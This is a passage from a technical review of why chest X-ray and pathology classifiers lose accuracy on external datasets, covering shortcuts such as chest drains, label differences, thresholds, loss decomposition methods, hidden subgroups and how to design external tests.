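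In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) trained networks on adults' chest X-rays from one collection, VinDr-CXR, and tested them on children's from another, PediCXR. They adapted six foundation models and two ordinary convolutional networks in three ways each, from training only the final layer to training the whole network. All 24 combinations did worse on children. The best combination's score fell from about 0.92 to 0.79, and the average drop was between 0.17 and 0.22, depending on how much of the network they trained.

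Age probably accounts for a good deal of this, because children's chests look different and the same disease can appear differently in them. But Inácio and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate age from the other differences between the collections, such as how the films were labelled. Three radiologists read each adult training film, and the label was positive if any of them reported the disease, whereas a single radiologist read each child's film. A borderline film that any one radiologist would call positive with a probability of 40% would have a $1-0.6^3$, or 78%, chance of a positive label under the adult rule, compared with 40% under the children's rule.

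One of their results seems to have a cause other than difficulty. The model BioViL-T, with only its final layer trained, had an AUC of 0.81 on adults and 0.39 on children. As at hospital 3 in the four-hospital example, an AUC this far below 0.5 suggests that some link the model had learned from adults was reversed in children. That link could involve a feature of the patient's body rather than an artefact. The low AUC could also be partly due to chance, because some of the diseases were rare among the children.

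A study that moved between two American hospitals avoids the problem of age but runs into others. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks on CheXpert and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, whose labels come from the same software. (This study is separate from those of 2021 and 2023 whose first authors were also called Zhang.) The AUCs were:

| Network | Finding | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | Fall |
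|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Pneumothorax | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.078 |
| ResNet-50 | Pleural effusion | 0.932 | 0.855 | 0.077 |
| DenseNet-121 | Pneumothorax | 0.935 | 0.810 | 0.125 |
| DenseNet-121 | Pleural effusion | 0.926 | 0.853 | 0.073 |

The internal scores are probably too high. They come from only 202 films, which the researchers had also used to choose the best of ten stages of training. The ResNet's internal AUC for pneumothorax has a 95% confidence interval of 0.809 to 0.989, which includes the external score. The labels also differ. The collections share the same labelling software, but radiologists labelled the small CheXpert validation set by looking at the films. The Cambridge results suggest that this difference alone would lower the scores modestly.

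Zhang and colleagues also tested whether accompanying diseases mattered by comparing the MIMIC-CXR films that showed only the two findings with those that also showed others. The scores did not differ clearly, but the first group had only 20 cases of pneumothorax.

They suspect that the DenseNet uses a shortcut, because its heatmaps centred on the upper right lung in 15 of 18 confident, correct detections of pneumothorax and in all 8 confident false alarms. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a network that usually detects pneumothorax in one place will also raise most of its false alarms there.

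Testing people on the same films can show whether the cases are hard. Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, tested a commercial tool, trained on more than 600,000 radiographs, on 300 that the lead author had picked to be at least as difficult as a British qualifying examination. The tool correctly classified 79.5% of the films it could interpret. The 26 radiologists tested, who had recently passed the real examination, averaged only 84.8%, which suggests that hard cases partly explain its score. The tool's sensitivity was about the same as theirs, but its specificity was lower, at 75% compared with 87%.

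### Poorer images and thresholds carried over

A blurred or noisy film can hide a sign of disease or create a false one. If poor images at a second hospital make a shadow seem to appear in 70% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, the AUC of the shadow-only classifier is 0.70, the same as with early disease, so we cannot tell from the AUC alone whether the disease is fainter or the images are worse.

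There is also no dependable automatic check on image quality. Fytas and colleagues took 323 films, altered settings such as contrast and sharpness to make 1,571 versions, and had radiologists and radiographers rate how usable each was for diagnosis. Common measures of image quality often did not match the ratings. This part of the study did not test any classifier. Public collections also hold films at a much lower resolution than hospitals use, and Rafferty and Rajan warn that shrinking a film can obscure small nodules.

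Thresholds can cause a much more dramatic fall, as they did when Rafferty and Rajan carried theirs over unchanged. Here is one of their networks, a ResNet101 trained on ChestX-ray14, with each score averaged over six labels:

| | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.913 | 0.895 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| Sensitivity | 78.7% | 99.1% |
| Specificity | 84.2% | 8.9% |
| F1 | 0.711 | 0.268 |

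The network ranked the Spanish films almost as well as the American ones, but its outputs were higher on the Spanish films, so nearly all of them exceeded the old thresholds and specificity fell sharply. New thresholds would recover most of the lost performance. The F1 scores alone would wrongly suggest that the network had learned nothing about disease.

Recalibrating at the training hospital does not solve this. Zhang and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which divides a network's log-odds by a constant $T$ chosen to make its probabilities fit the validation data. The best $T$ on CheXpert was between 0.75 and 0.82. On MIMIC-CXR, these values barely changed overall calibration and raised the networks' average confidence in their wrong answers in all four cases, for example from 0.72 to 0.76. Zhang and colleagues treat this increase as a finding, but it follows from the arithmetic, because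 dividing by a number below 1 moves every output, right or wrong, further from 50% without changing which side it is on. The experiment does show that a correction that suits one hospital need not help at another.

### Seven networks on four collections

Rafferty and Rajan ran the broadest of these experiments. They trained seven kinds of network on each of the four public collections and tested every one on all four. They kept only films taken with the beam passing from back to front, so the direction of the beam cannot explain any difference. The table gives the range of AUCs over the seven networks, averaged over six labels (five diseases and "no finding"):

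| Trained on | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.74–0.85 | 0.56–0.70 | 0.48–0.61 | 0.54–0.88 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.50–0.58 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.48–0.74 | 0.49–0.86 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.51–0.69 | 0.87–0.92 | 0.72–0.90 |
| PadChest | 0.53–0.65 | 0.48–0.68 | 0.81–0.83 | 0.92–0.94 |

Many of the external scores are close to chance. Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pair of datasets matters more than the design of the network. They also link the lower scores to traces in the images that identify each hospital, which their source classifier could detect almost perfectly. There are reasons to doubt both conclusions.

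Take the design of the network first. Of the networks trained on MIMIC-CXR, one scored 0.86 on PadChest and another 0.49. This could reflect their designs or just luck, because the researchers trained each network once, with a single random seed. Inácio and colleagues used three seeds, and in the worst case the score on children varied between them with a standard deviation of 0.11, while the score on adults varied by 0.01. A single run is a poor guide to an external score. (PadChest also had only 48 films with pneumothorax, or about five in its test set. But one label out of six can move the average by at most 0.17, so this cannot account for the whole difference.)

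Each of these networks was trained on a single collection, with every film from the same source, so recognising the source could not have helped it predict disease. The source classifier shows that images differ between collections, and such differences can lower a network's accuracy even if it never used them to predict disease. The networks may still have relied on shortcuts within one hospital, such as a chest drain, but the source classifier provides no evidence about those.

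Rafferty and Rajan also found that the precision-recall area fell further than the AUC, and they conclude that ranking suffered less than precision and recall. The precision-recall area probably fell further only because random guessing gives it a lower value. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In three of the four collections, the counts for the six labels add up exactly to the total, so the average prevalence is one in six and guessing would give an average precision-recall area of about 0.17. When their ResNet50 moved from MIMIC-CXR to CheXpert, both scores fell to about the level of guessing, the AUC from 0.873 to 0.516 and the precision-recall area from 0.667 to 0.167.

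The near-random scores between CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR are the hardest to believe. The same software labelled both datasets, and Zhang and colleagues scored at least 0.81 when they trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR. They tested only two findings, which may be easier than the average of six. But even if their ResNet-50 had done no better than guessing on four more, its average would have been about 0.62, compared with 0.56 for Rafferty and Rajan's ResNet50.

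Training set size does not explain the difference either. Rafferty and Rajan trained on about 11,000 CheXpert films and Zhang and colleagues on 191,027, but Boland and colleagues trained on fewer than 3,000 and lost only 0.02 between the same two collections.

The way the classes were balanced may have contributed. Rafferty and Rajan used one-sided selection, an undersampling method that removes films from the larger class if they lie very close to films from the smaller one or add little information. They did this before splitting the data, so it changed the test films as well. Removing healthy films that look like diseased ones makes the internal test easier than real practice. The selection can also create an artificial link between the label and the features used to judge closeness. But the other collections went through the same procedure, which should have made the external tests easier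 too. Undersampling could therefore inflate the internal scores without explaining why the external ones are so close to 0.5.

Image preparation is a more likely cause. When the ResNet50 trained on ChestX-ray14 was tested on MIMIC-CXR, its average sensitivity was 99.9% and its average specificity 0.1%. (The paper's text swaps these two figures, but they can't be right that way round with its F1 of 0.286, because a classifier that finds 0.1% of cases cannot have an F1 above about 0.002.) Both averages include "no finding", so the network flagged practically every film as normal and as showing all five diseases. A misleading marker or drain seems unlikely to cause that. Pixel values on the wrong scale could, by pushing all the outputs past their thresholds at once, but this is a guess because the paper does not say how the films were resized.

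The experiment shows that a network's score can fall sharply when it is tested on a different collection from the one it was trained on, but this doesn't establish that shortcuts caused the drop. The most extreme figures are probably a poor guide to how networks behave when researchers prepare the images the same way in both collections.

### Dividing a fall among its causes

It would help to know how much each of these causes contributes to the fall in accuracy. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) proposes a method called DISDE, which splits a rise in a model's average loss into a part due to a change in the images, $P(X)$, and a part due to a change in how the labels relate to the images, $P(Y\mid X)$.

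The difficulty is that one can compare the meaning of an image at two hospitals only if that kind of image turns up at both. The method therefore defines a shared distribution, which gives most weight to images that are common at the source $s$ and at the target $t$:

$$p_c(x)\propto\frac{p_s(x)\,p_t(x)}{p_s(x)+p_t(x)}$$

Let $R_s(x)$ be the model's average loss on image $x$ with the labels that such images get at the source, and $R_t(x)$ its average loss with those they get at the target. The rise in loss is then the sum of three terms:

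$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_t[R_t]-\mathbb{E}_s[R_s]={}&\big(\mathbb{E}_c[R_s]-\mathbb{E}_s[R_s]\big)\\&+\mathbb{E}_c[R_t-R_s]\\&+\big(\mathbb{E}_t[R_t]-\mathbb{E}_c[R_t]\big)\end{aligned}$$

The first term is large if the target dataset has more of the images that the model already tended to misclassify. Reweighting the training data may help with those. The second is large if the same images have different labels in the target dataset, in which case developers may need new labels or extra information about the patients. The third is large if the model does badly on images that were rare or absent in training, and the remedy is to collect more of them.

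The four-hospital example has only four kinds of film, so one can do the sum by hand. This is the classifier that flags every patient with a marker, moving from hospital 1 to hospital 2, where the marker means nothing:

| Film shows | Share, hospital 1 | Share, hospital 2 | Share, shared distribution | Error rate, hospital 1 | Error rate, hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker and shadow | 37% | 25% | 32% | 3% | 20% |
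| Marker only | 13% | 25% | 18% | 31% | 80% |
| Shadow only | 13% | 25% | 18% | 31% | 80% |
| Neither | 37% | 25% | 32% | 3% | 20% |

The overall error rate rises by 40 percentage points, from 10% to 50%. The three terms account for 2.9, 28.9 and 8.1 points (they don't sum to exactly 40 because of rounding). So about 29 points come from the change in $P(Y\mid X)$ and 11 from the change in the images.

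Another approach uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are the $n$ parts of the distribution that may have changed. Let $v(C)$ be the loss when only the parts in the set $C$ have changed. The share of part $i$ is what it adds to the loss, averaged over every order in which the changes could happen:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\not\ni i}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big]$$

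The two parts can be changed in only two orders. If the images change first, the error rate rises from 10% to 16.7%, and changing $P(Y\mid X)$ then raises it to 50%. If $P(Y\mid X)$ changes first, the rate rises to 35.6% and then to 50%. The share due to $P(Y\mid X)$ is the average of 33.3 and 25.6 points, or 29.4, and the other 10.6 points are due to the images. The two methods give nearly the same result here.

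DISDE is harder to apply to real X-rays. To estimate the shared distribution, Cai and colleagues train a source classifier. If it gives an image a probability $g$ of coming from the target dataset, the image gets the weight $g$ if it came from the source dataset and $1-g$ if it came from the target. An image therefore gets a large weight only if the classifier is unsure or wrong about where it came from. But Rafferty and Rajan's source classifier correctly identified every MIMIC-CXR film and 99.9% of PadChest films, which leaves almost no overlap between the two collections.

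Cai and colleagues allow for this by letting the user replace the image with a summary of it, such as the features the model extracts. They used this approach on satellite images to study why a technique for adapting a model to new regions did no better than ordinary training. Using a summary may not be enough for chest X-rays, since Compton and colleagues found that even the features of disease classifiers separated the hospitals almost perfectly.

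Better estimates would not show why $P(Y\mid X)$ changed. In the example, the 29 points attributed to $P(Y\mid X)$ come from a broken artefact link. A patient with a marker and no shadow has a 69% chance of disease at hospital 1 and a 20% chance at hospital 2. But a changed labelling rule could produce the same numbers.

A hypothetical seventh hospital has the same mix of films as hospital 2, but markers are associated with disease there as they are at hospital 1, so a patient with a marker and no shadow has a 69% chance of being ill. The people who label the films go mainly by the shadow. They mark 80% of films with a shadow as positive and 20% of those without, whether or not there is a marker. The classifier's accuracy is 50% when measured against these labels, as at hospital 2, but 83% when measured against the patients' true condition.

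Films and labels have the same joint distribution at hospitals 2 and 7, so no method that uses only films and labels can tell the two apart. Cai and colleagues list changes in measurement error and in unrecorded confounders as causes of a shift in $P(Y\mid X)$. To find out which of these caused a fall in accuracy, somebody has to check the labels against other evidence, such as a biopsy or a later scan.

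## Why a good external result does not rule out shortcuts

A classifier that relies on a shortcut can score as well at a second hospital as at the first if the shortcut is linked to the disease in the same way at both. Hospital 4 in the worked example is such a case.

*SpurBreast* (2025) shows that a classifier can score well on images it was not trained on if they share a misleading correlation with the training set. In its breast MRI data, the strength of the scanner's magnet correlated with the label in the training and validation images. Networks reached nearly 100% accuracy on the validation images but only about 50% on the test images, which did not share this correlation. Test accuracy stayed above 70% when the misleading clue was ethnicity, menopausal status or type of surgery. If a second hospital happened to use its stronger scanner for the same kind of patient, accuracy on its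 images would be misleadingly high, as it was on the validation set.

Some shortcuts are much more likely than others to recur in an external dataset. The inverted colours of the emergency department films at Mount Sinai came from one hospital's archive, but letters in the corner of a film are a convention nearly everywhere. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined a type of network that divides an image into patches and weights them by relevance. One component of the network gave more weight to annotation marks than to the lungs in 62% of 200 COVID-19 X-rays and 79% of 200 X-rays from ChestX-ray14. This doesn't show that the marks changed any diagnosis, and they would raise an external score only if they were associated with the same disease in both the training and external data. In the COVID-19 datasets, shoulder position and the share of men did have the same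 association with disease in both.

### Chest drains

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. The X-rays they then take to check on the lung show both the pneumothorax and the drain. Since doctors in any hospital insert the drain after the diagnosis, the link between drains and pneumothorax should hold in almost any second dataset.

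The patients who most need a detector are the ones without a drain. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless, as Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They took a network that reproduced CheXNet, and a radiologist looked through its mistakes on ChestX-ray14. Many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without drains. The radiologist then labelled the test films for drains, and the team scored the two groups separately:

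| | All pneumothoraces | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| PPV | not reported | 0.90 | 0.60 |

About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly measures performance on patients doctors had already treated. Part of the difference in PPV probably comes from prevalence, because pneumothorax is more common among people with drains. The overall AUC also doesn't quite match the AUCs for pneumothoraces with and without drains. If the team had compared both groups with the same healthy films, the overall AUC would be the weighted average, $0.8\times0.94+0.2\times0.77$, or 0.91. The healthy films or the share of drains must have differed somewhere in the calculation.

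In a second check, which did not need the drain labels, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the pneumothorax films by the network's internal features. A drain was present in 17% of the films in the cluster with many errors and 84% of those in the cluster with few errors.

All of this was an internal test. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, added the external one. They trained networks on CheXpert, half of the images showing pneumothorax, and tested them on CheXpert and ChestX-ray14. Two data science students labelled the drains in CheXpert, and the radiologist's labels served for ChestX-ray14. Each test had 300 films with pneumothorax and 300 without. None of the films without pneumothorax had a drain, so drains were a usable clue whenever they appeared. These are the AUCs for networks trained on 24,000 images:

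| Pneumothorax films in the test | CheXpert (internal) | ChestX-ray14 (external) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with drains | 0.847 | 0.811 | 0.036 |
| Half with drains | 0.810 | 0.744 | 0.066 |
| None with drains | 0.767 | 0.655 | 0.112 |

On the other dataset, the networks' performance fell three times as much for untreated patients as for patients treated with a chest drain. Whatever helped the networks with the treated patients carried over better than their ability to detect a collapsed lung without a drain.

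A tester who had only the middle row would see a gap of 0.066, which is quite ordinary for chest X-rays and would not reveal the 0.655. If the internal test had the half-and-half mix and every pneumothorax at the second hospital had a drain, the scores would be 0.810 and 0.811, and the network would seem to generalise perfectly.

More training data did not remove the difference. With 4,000 training images, the external AUC was 0.171 higher for patients with drains than for patients without. With 24,000 it was still 0.156 higher. (The external scores varied by about 0.03 between training runs, so the small change means little.)

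DeGrave and colleagues edited films by swapping markers, but neither of the two drain studies edited the drains out. Patients with drains are also more likely to be lying in bed with other tubes and wires on them, so the networks may have used those clues as well. Which of these clues the networks used makes no difference for a patient who walks in with an undiagnosed pneumothorax, because that patient has none of them.

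### Tumour biomarkers that occur together

The link between chest drains and pneumothorax holds across hospitals because doctors everywhere treat the condition in much the same way. Biology can also make a shortcut work across datasets. A biomarker is a molecular property of a tumour, such as a mutation, that can guide treatment. Finding one normally requires a laboratory test, but many teams have trained networks to predict biomarkers from ordinary stained slides.

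The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* describes a 2026 study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* led by Muhammad Dawood. The researchers analysed more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, bowel, lung and endometrial cancers and found that networks often predicted one biomarker by detecting another feature that tends to occur with it. For example, mutations in the gene *BRAF* often occur in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), where faulty DNA repair lets errors build up in repetitive stretches of DNA. A network that recognises MSI can therefore predict *BRAF* mutations fairly well without detecting any effect of the mutation itself.

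An invented set of 1,000 tumours shows how far that could take it:

| | *BRAF* mutated | *BRAF* not mutated |
|---|---|---|
| MSI | 100 | 100 |
| No MSI | 40 | 760 |

Suppose a network detects MSI perfectly but has learned nothing else that predicts *BRAF* mutation. It flags 100 of the 140 mutated tumours (71%) and 100 of the 860 others (12%), which gives an AUC of 0.80. At a second hospital whose patients have the same biology, its AUC would again be 0.80. But among tumours with MSI, it gives every tumour the same output, so its AUC is 0.5. The same is true among tumours without MSI.

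The Warwick researchers made this kind of comparison on real tumours by scoring the networks within groups of patients who were alike in the confounding feature, such as only MSI-positive tumours or only high-grade breast cancers. Accuracy "fell substantially", according to the press release, which gives no scores for the separate groups.

The size of the fall matters, because a network that detected both MSI and some direct trace of the mutation would also score lower among MSI-positive tumours, where MSI status cannot distinguish mutated from unmutated tumours. An AUC near 0.5 within the groups would mean that the network had learned almost nothing specific to *BRAF*, while a fall from 0.85 to 0.75 would mean that it had learned a good deal.

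The researchers also compared the networks with a much simpler predictor, tumour grade, which pathologists already record. For certain tasks the networks reached accuracy scores of just over 80%, against about 75% from grade alone. An external test would not normally show how close grade alone comes either, since grade can be about as informative at the second hospital as at the first.

### How an average hides a failing group

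A single score can hide a shortcut because it combines patients for whom the shortcut works with patients for whom it doesn't. Suppose a pneumothorax classifier relies on chest drains, and finds 95% of the pneumothorax patients who have one and 50% of those who don't. At the first hospital, 80 of 100 pneumothorax patients have drains. The classifier finds 76 of those 80 and 10 of the other 20, so its sensitivity is 86%. At the second hospital, 180 of 200 have drains. The classifier finds 171 of those 180 and 10 of the other 20, so its sensitivity is 90.5%.

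The external score is higher than the internal one, even though the classifier misses half of the untreated patients at both hospitals. A second classifier that finds 80% of each group would have a sensitivity of 80% everywhere. It would look clearly worse but find 16 of the 20 untreated patients instead of 10.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this kind of problem hidden stratification, meaning that a label covers distinct groups of patients that nobody has labelled separately. A network can do poorly on one of these groups without relying on a shortcut. In their data on hip fractures, a network with an AUC of 0.994 found 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, probably because subtle fractures are hard to see and there were few to learn from. Some failures also matter little in practice. Another network did poorly on worn joints, but the researchers thought this was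 unlikely to affect patients because worn joints are seldom an urgent or surprising finding.

The groups can also be demographic. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR to detect an enlarged heart, pleural effusion, pneumothorax or "no finding". They varied the settings and used several methods meant to stop networks from relying on age, race or sex. For each network they measured the fairness gap, the difference between two groups in the rate of the more dangerous error. That error is missing a disease or, for "no finding", calling an ill patient healthy.

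The gaps between age groups were as large as 30 percentage points. Networks whose internal features contained more information about a patient's age, race or sex also tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 for "no finding" and age. This is what one would expect if the networks used these attributes as shortcuts, but it does not prove that they did.

They then tested the networks on other chest X-ray collections. Networks with higher internal AUCs also had higher external AUCs, but fairness often did not carry over. In 5 of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, the networks that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in another 3 the relation was only weakly positive. A developer who chose a network for its AUC and small fairness gap on internal data could therefore get a good external AUC and still have a large fairness gap at a new hospital.

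The preprint *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in the other direction, from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR. On CheXpert, a "no finding" network misclassified ill women and ill men as healthy equally often. On MIMIC-CXR, this error became 3.9 percentage points more common for women and 0.8 points more common for men. The small average rise of a little over 2 points does not show that most of the increase was among women.

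Methods that correct the gap at one hospital may thus be fitting that hospital's pattern. Yang and colleagues found that the networks with the least demographic information in their features were often the fairest on new data. *MIMM-X* (2025) used a harsher test, linking pleural effusion to patients' sex and age in the training X-rays and then reversing the link. Every existing method it compared except rebalancing the training data fell to about 50% accuracy, while the paper's own method reached 70.4%. An external dataset with the same link as the training data would not have revealed these failures.

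### Groups that nobody recorded

*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises reporting results separately for different groups, because an average can mislead. This is possible only if someone has recorded the relevant attribute. Yang and colleagues could compare men with women because the datasets record sex, but ChestX-ray14 came without labels for drains. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about subtle differences in how a machine forms the image, which clinical records do not mention.

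Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for failing groups without using any such records. They started from the common observation that models with higher internal accuracy usually have higher external accuracy too. Many researchers took this to mean that harmful shortcuts are rare, since a model that relied on a shortcut for its internal accuracy should lose that accuracy on external data.

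They trained 1,800 networks on four chest X-ray collections to separate films with any abnormal finding from films with none, and used 71,433 films from MIMIC-CXR as the external test. Over all of these films, internal and external accuracy had a correlation of 0.86. They then searched for a subset of the films on which the correlation was as low as possible. If $z_{ij}$ is 1 when network $i$ classifies film $j$ correctly and 0 otherwise, the network's accuracy on a subset $S$ is

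$$\text{acc}_i(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S} z_{ij}$$

and the search chooses $S$, for a fixed size, to minimise the correlation between $\text{acc}_i(S)$ and internal accuracy across the networks. (They also rescale the accuracies first.) On a subset of 55,000 films, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60. The networks that did better internally tended to do worse on most of the external films.

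It seems odd that the overall correlation can be so positive when it is negative for three quarters of the films. Here is an invented example with two networks:

| | Films | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal accuracy | | 80% | 90% |
| Larger external group | 750 | 540 right (72%) | 525 right (70%) |
| Smaller external group | 250 | 100 right (40%) | 175 right (70%) |
| All external films | 1,000 | 640 right (64%) | 700 right (70%) |

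Network B performs better on the internal data and on the external films overall. It is slightly worse on three quarters of the external films, but its large gain on the remaining quarter outweighs that loss.

A search through so many possible subsets will find odd patterns by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues kept some networks out of the search and checked the correlation on those. Random subsets of the same size had a strongly positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified films had a weak one, so the method was not just selecting difficult films. The size of the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation varied a lot between tasks. For tumour detection on tissue slides, it was 60,000 of 146,722 images from one hospital, but for a set of drawings and photographs of everyday objects it was only 250 of 3,929.

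The chest X-ray result has been interpreted, plausibly, as a sign that the better networks rely on misleading correlations, but differences in labelling could produce the same pattern. If MIMIC-CXR labels certain films by a different rule from the training collections, then the better a network has learned the training rule, the more often its answers on those films will be counted as errors. Testing new networks doesn't rule this out, because they learned from the same labels. The result is better evidence that averages can mislead than it is a measure of how common shortcuts are.

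### How a dataset stops being external

So far we have assumed that the second dataset is independent of the classifier. Public datasets often aren't, and when they aren't, a good score is even weaker evidence that the classifier doesn't rely on shortcuts.

The most common way to lose independence is to look at the external score and act on it. If a team trains 20 networks, tests all of them on the second dataset and publishes the best, that dataset has become part of the tuning. Suppose the 20 networks are equally good and each external AUC has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.04, roughly that of the Indiana scores in the study by Zech and colleagues. The best of the 20 will on average score about 0.075 too high, which is enough to hide most of the generalisation gaps in that study. (Networks tested on the same films tend to make the same errors, so the real effect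 would be smaller.)

A bigger test set reduces random error, but choosing networks by external score still selects for shortcuts that the external test can't detect. If some of the 20 networks rely on chest drains and others on one hospital's markers, the drain networks will score higher on the external test, because drains work as a clue in both places. The same selection can happen slowly across a whole field, even if each team runs its own test only once, because researchers have used the same few chest X-ray collections for years and keep the designs that do well on them. Yang and colleagues avoided the problem within their own study by choosing their best networks on internal data alone.

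Public collections can also overlap. Yang and colleagues list Bethesda, Maryland, as the location of both ChestX-ray14 and SIIM, a collection for detecting pneumothorax. Training on one and testing on the other would look like an external test, but the two could share machines, imaging practices and even patients. Collections assembled from older ones are riskier still, since the same film can appear in two of them under different file names.

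If the same patients appear in both datasets, the effect can be large. *More slices, less truth* looked at how published studies of medical images had built their test sets. Studies that drew test images at random, so that the same patients could appear in training, usually reported accuracies above 95%. Those that kept patients apart reported 60% to 90%. The studies covered different tasks, so the comparison is loose. To illustrate the effect on an external score, suppose a network is right on 75% of new films and 98% of films it has trained on. If 30% of the "external" films are duplicates of training films, it will score about 82%.

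Pretraining causes a similar problem that is harder to spot. Many recent classifiers start from a large network that other developers trained on as many chest X-rays as they could find, often together with the radiologists' reports. A hospital can adapt this network to its own X-rays, test it on a public collection and truthfully report that it never trained on that collection, even though the original developers did. If they used the reports, the network has in effect been trained on the test labels. If they used only the images, it has still adapted to the look of images from the machines used for that collection, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would work on images from an unfamiliar machine. When the developers do not publish a list of their training data, outsiders cannot check for this overlap.

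### When a shared shortcut does no harm

Many machine learning researchers would not call a shortcut spurious if it worked in every hospital, and one might argue that such a shortcut is not a problem. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) found that researchers typically use "spurious" for a correlation that fails on new data, and often state explicitly that a correlation must generalise to not be spurious.

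Relying on a shortcut is acceptable in some cases. Suppose a hospital wants to count the pneumothoraces in its archive for a research project. Nearly all the patients have been treated, and a chest drain is good evidence that a patient had a pneumothorax, so a classifier that uses drains will count more accurately than one that ignores them. The classifier would be useless in the emergency department, where patients have yet to be treated, but that does not matter for this project.

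The link between the drain and the diagnosis also exists in the emergency department, but it doesn't help there because clinicians make the decision before they insert the drain. To count as holding everywhere, a link must hold among the patients whose care will depend on the classifier's output, at the time someone acts on it. Datasets from two countries can both fail to represent those patients if they consist largely of films taken after treatment, and adding a similar dataset from a third country would not change that.

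The *BRAF* case is less clear. The link with MSI comes from the biology of the tumours, so it probably will not vanish when a hospital buys a new scanner. A network that relies on it could reasonably help to decide which tumours to send for laboratory testing first. It would be a bad basis for choosing a drug, because in the invented example it is wrong about 140 tumours in 1,000, namely those with a *BRAF* mutation or MSI but not both. It also adds nothing if the laboratory has already tested the tumour for MSI, since the doctor then has the same information in a more reliable form.

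Even a correlation that helps a classifier can break down if it depends on how doctors treat patients. If hospitals began treating more small pneumothoraces without a drain, a classifier that relied on drains would miss more of them. An external test on X-rays taken before the change would not have revealed this.

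## How to design the test and what to add to it

An external test is better evidence about shortcuts if testers choose the second dataset with particular artefacts in mind and settle the details in advance. Anyone who has already seen the scores will find it hard to choose labels or thresholds impartially. A reasonable order of work is:

| Step | Problem or rival explanation it deals with |
|---|---|
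| 1. List the suspected artefacts and count them in each dataset | Nobody knows whether the test could detect reliance on them |
| 2. Choose datasets in which their link with the disease differs | The shortcut works in both places, so the score holds up |
| 3. Harmonise the labels and re-read a sample | The same film would get a different label |
| 4. Match view, age and severity | The second hospital's patients are harder to diagnose |
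| 5. Fix image preparation and thresholds | Pixel values or thresholds do not suit the new films |
| 6. Calculate how many cases the test needs | Chance |
| 7. Report AUC, calibration and subgroups | Prevalence has changed, or an average hides a failing group |
| 8. Repeat the test at several hospitals | Something peculiar to one hospital lowered the score |

### Finding suspects and choosing datasets

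Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues describe two manual ways to find features that a classifier may be wrongly relying on. In schema completion, someone labels part of the dataset for a feature such as a chest drain. In error auditing, someone looks for patterns in the classifier's outputs. They warn that error auditing is subjective and depends on the auditor's ability to see the difference. Nobody will spot faint scanner noise this way, so the list of suspected features should also include file metadata such as scanner model, department and date.

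Testers then count how many ill and healthy patients in each available dataset have images showing each suspected artefact. They look for a second hospital where these proportions differ from those in the training data.

Sometimes no hospital has the right shares, but testers can create them by leaving films out. Müller and Berens made their balanced and reversed test sets by subsampling in this way, and the same approach works on external data. Here is an invented external dataset for pneumothorax:

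| | All films | No link | Reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, with drain | 240 | 60 | 7 |
| Ill, without drain | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Healthy, with drain | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Healthy, without drain | 950 | 50 | 6 |

A classifier that relies on drains should score highest on the first version and lowest on the last. All three versions come from the same hospital and use the same machines and labelling rule, so these can't explain a drop in score between versions. Differences in severity still could, because patients without drains may have smaller pneumothoraces.

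### Making labels and patients comparable

Label harmonisation means mapping the labels of different datasets to one common set. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues harmonised the labels of 13 medical datasets in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (2024). For chest X-rays, they kept five findings that are labelled in MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14. For lung sound recordings, they merged asthma, pneumonia and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease into a single "abnormal" class. Merging gives the datasets a shared label, but one hospital's abnormal recordings may be mostly asthma and another's mostly pneumonia.

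Even when the findings are kept separate, a label may not mean the same thing in each dataset. In Ong Ly and colleagues' counts, 17% of MIMIC-CXR images are labelled as showing an enlarged heart, against 2.5% of ChestX-ray14 images, yet the figure for consolidation is about 4% in both. The patients may differ that much, or the radiologists may differ in which findings they mention.

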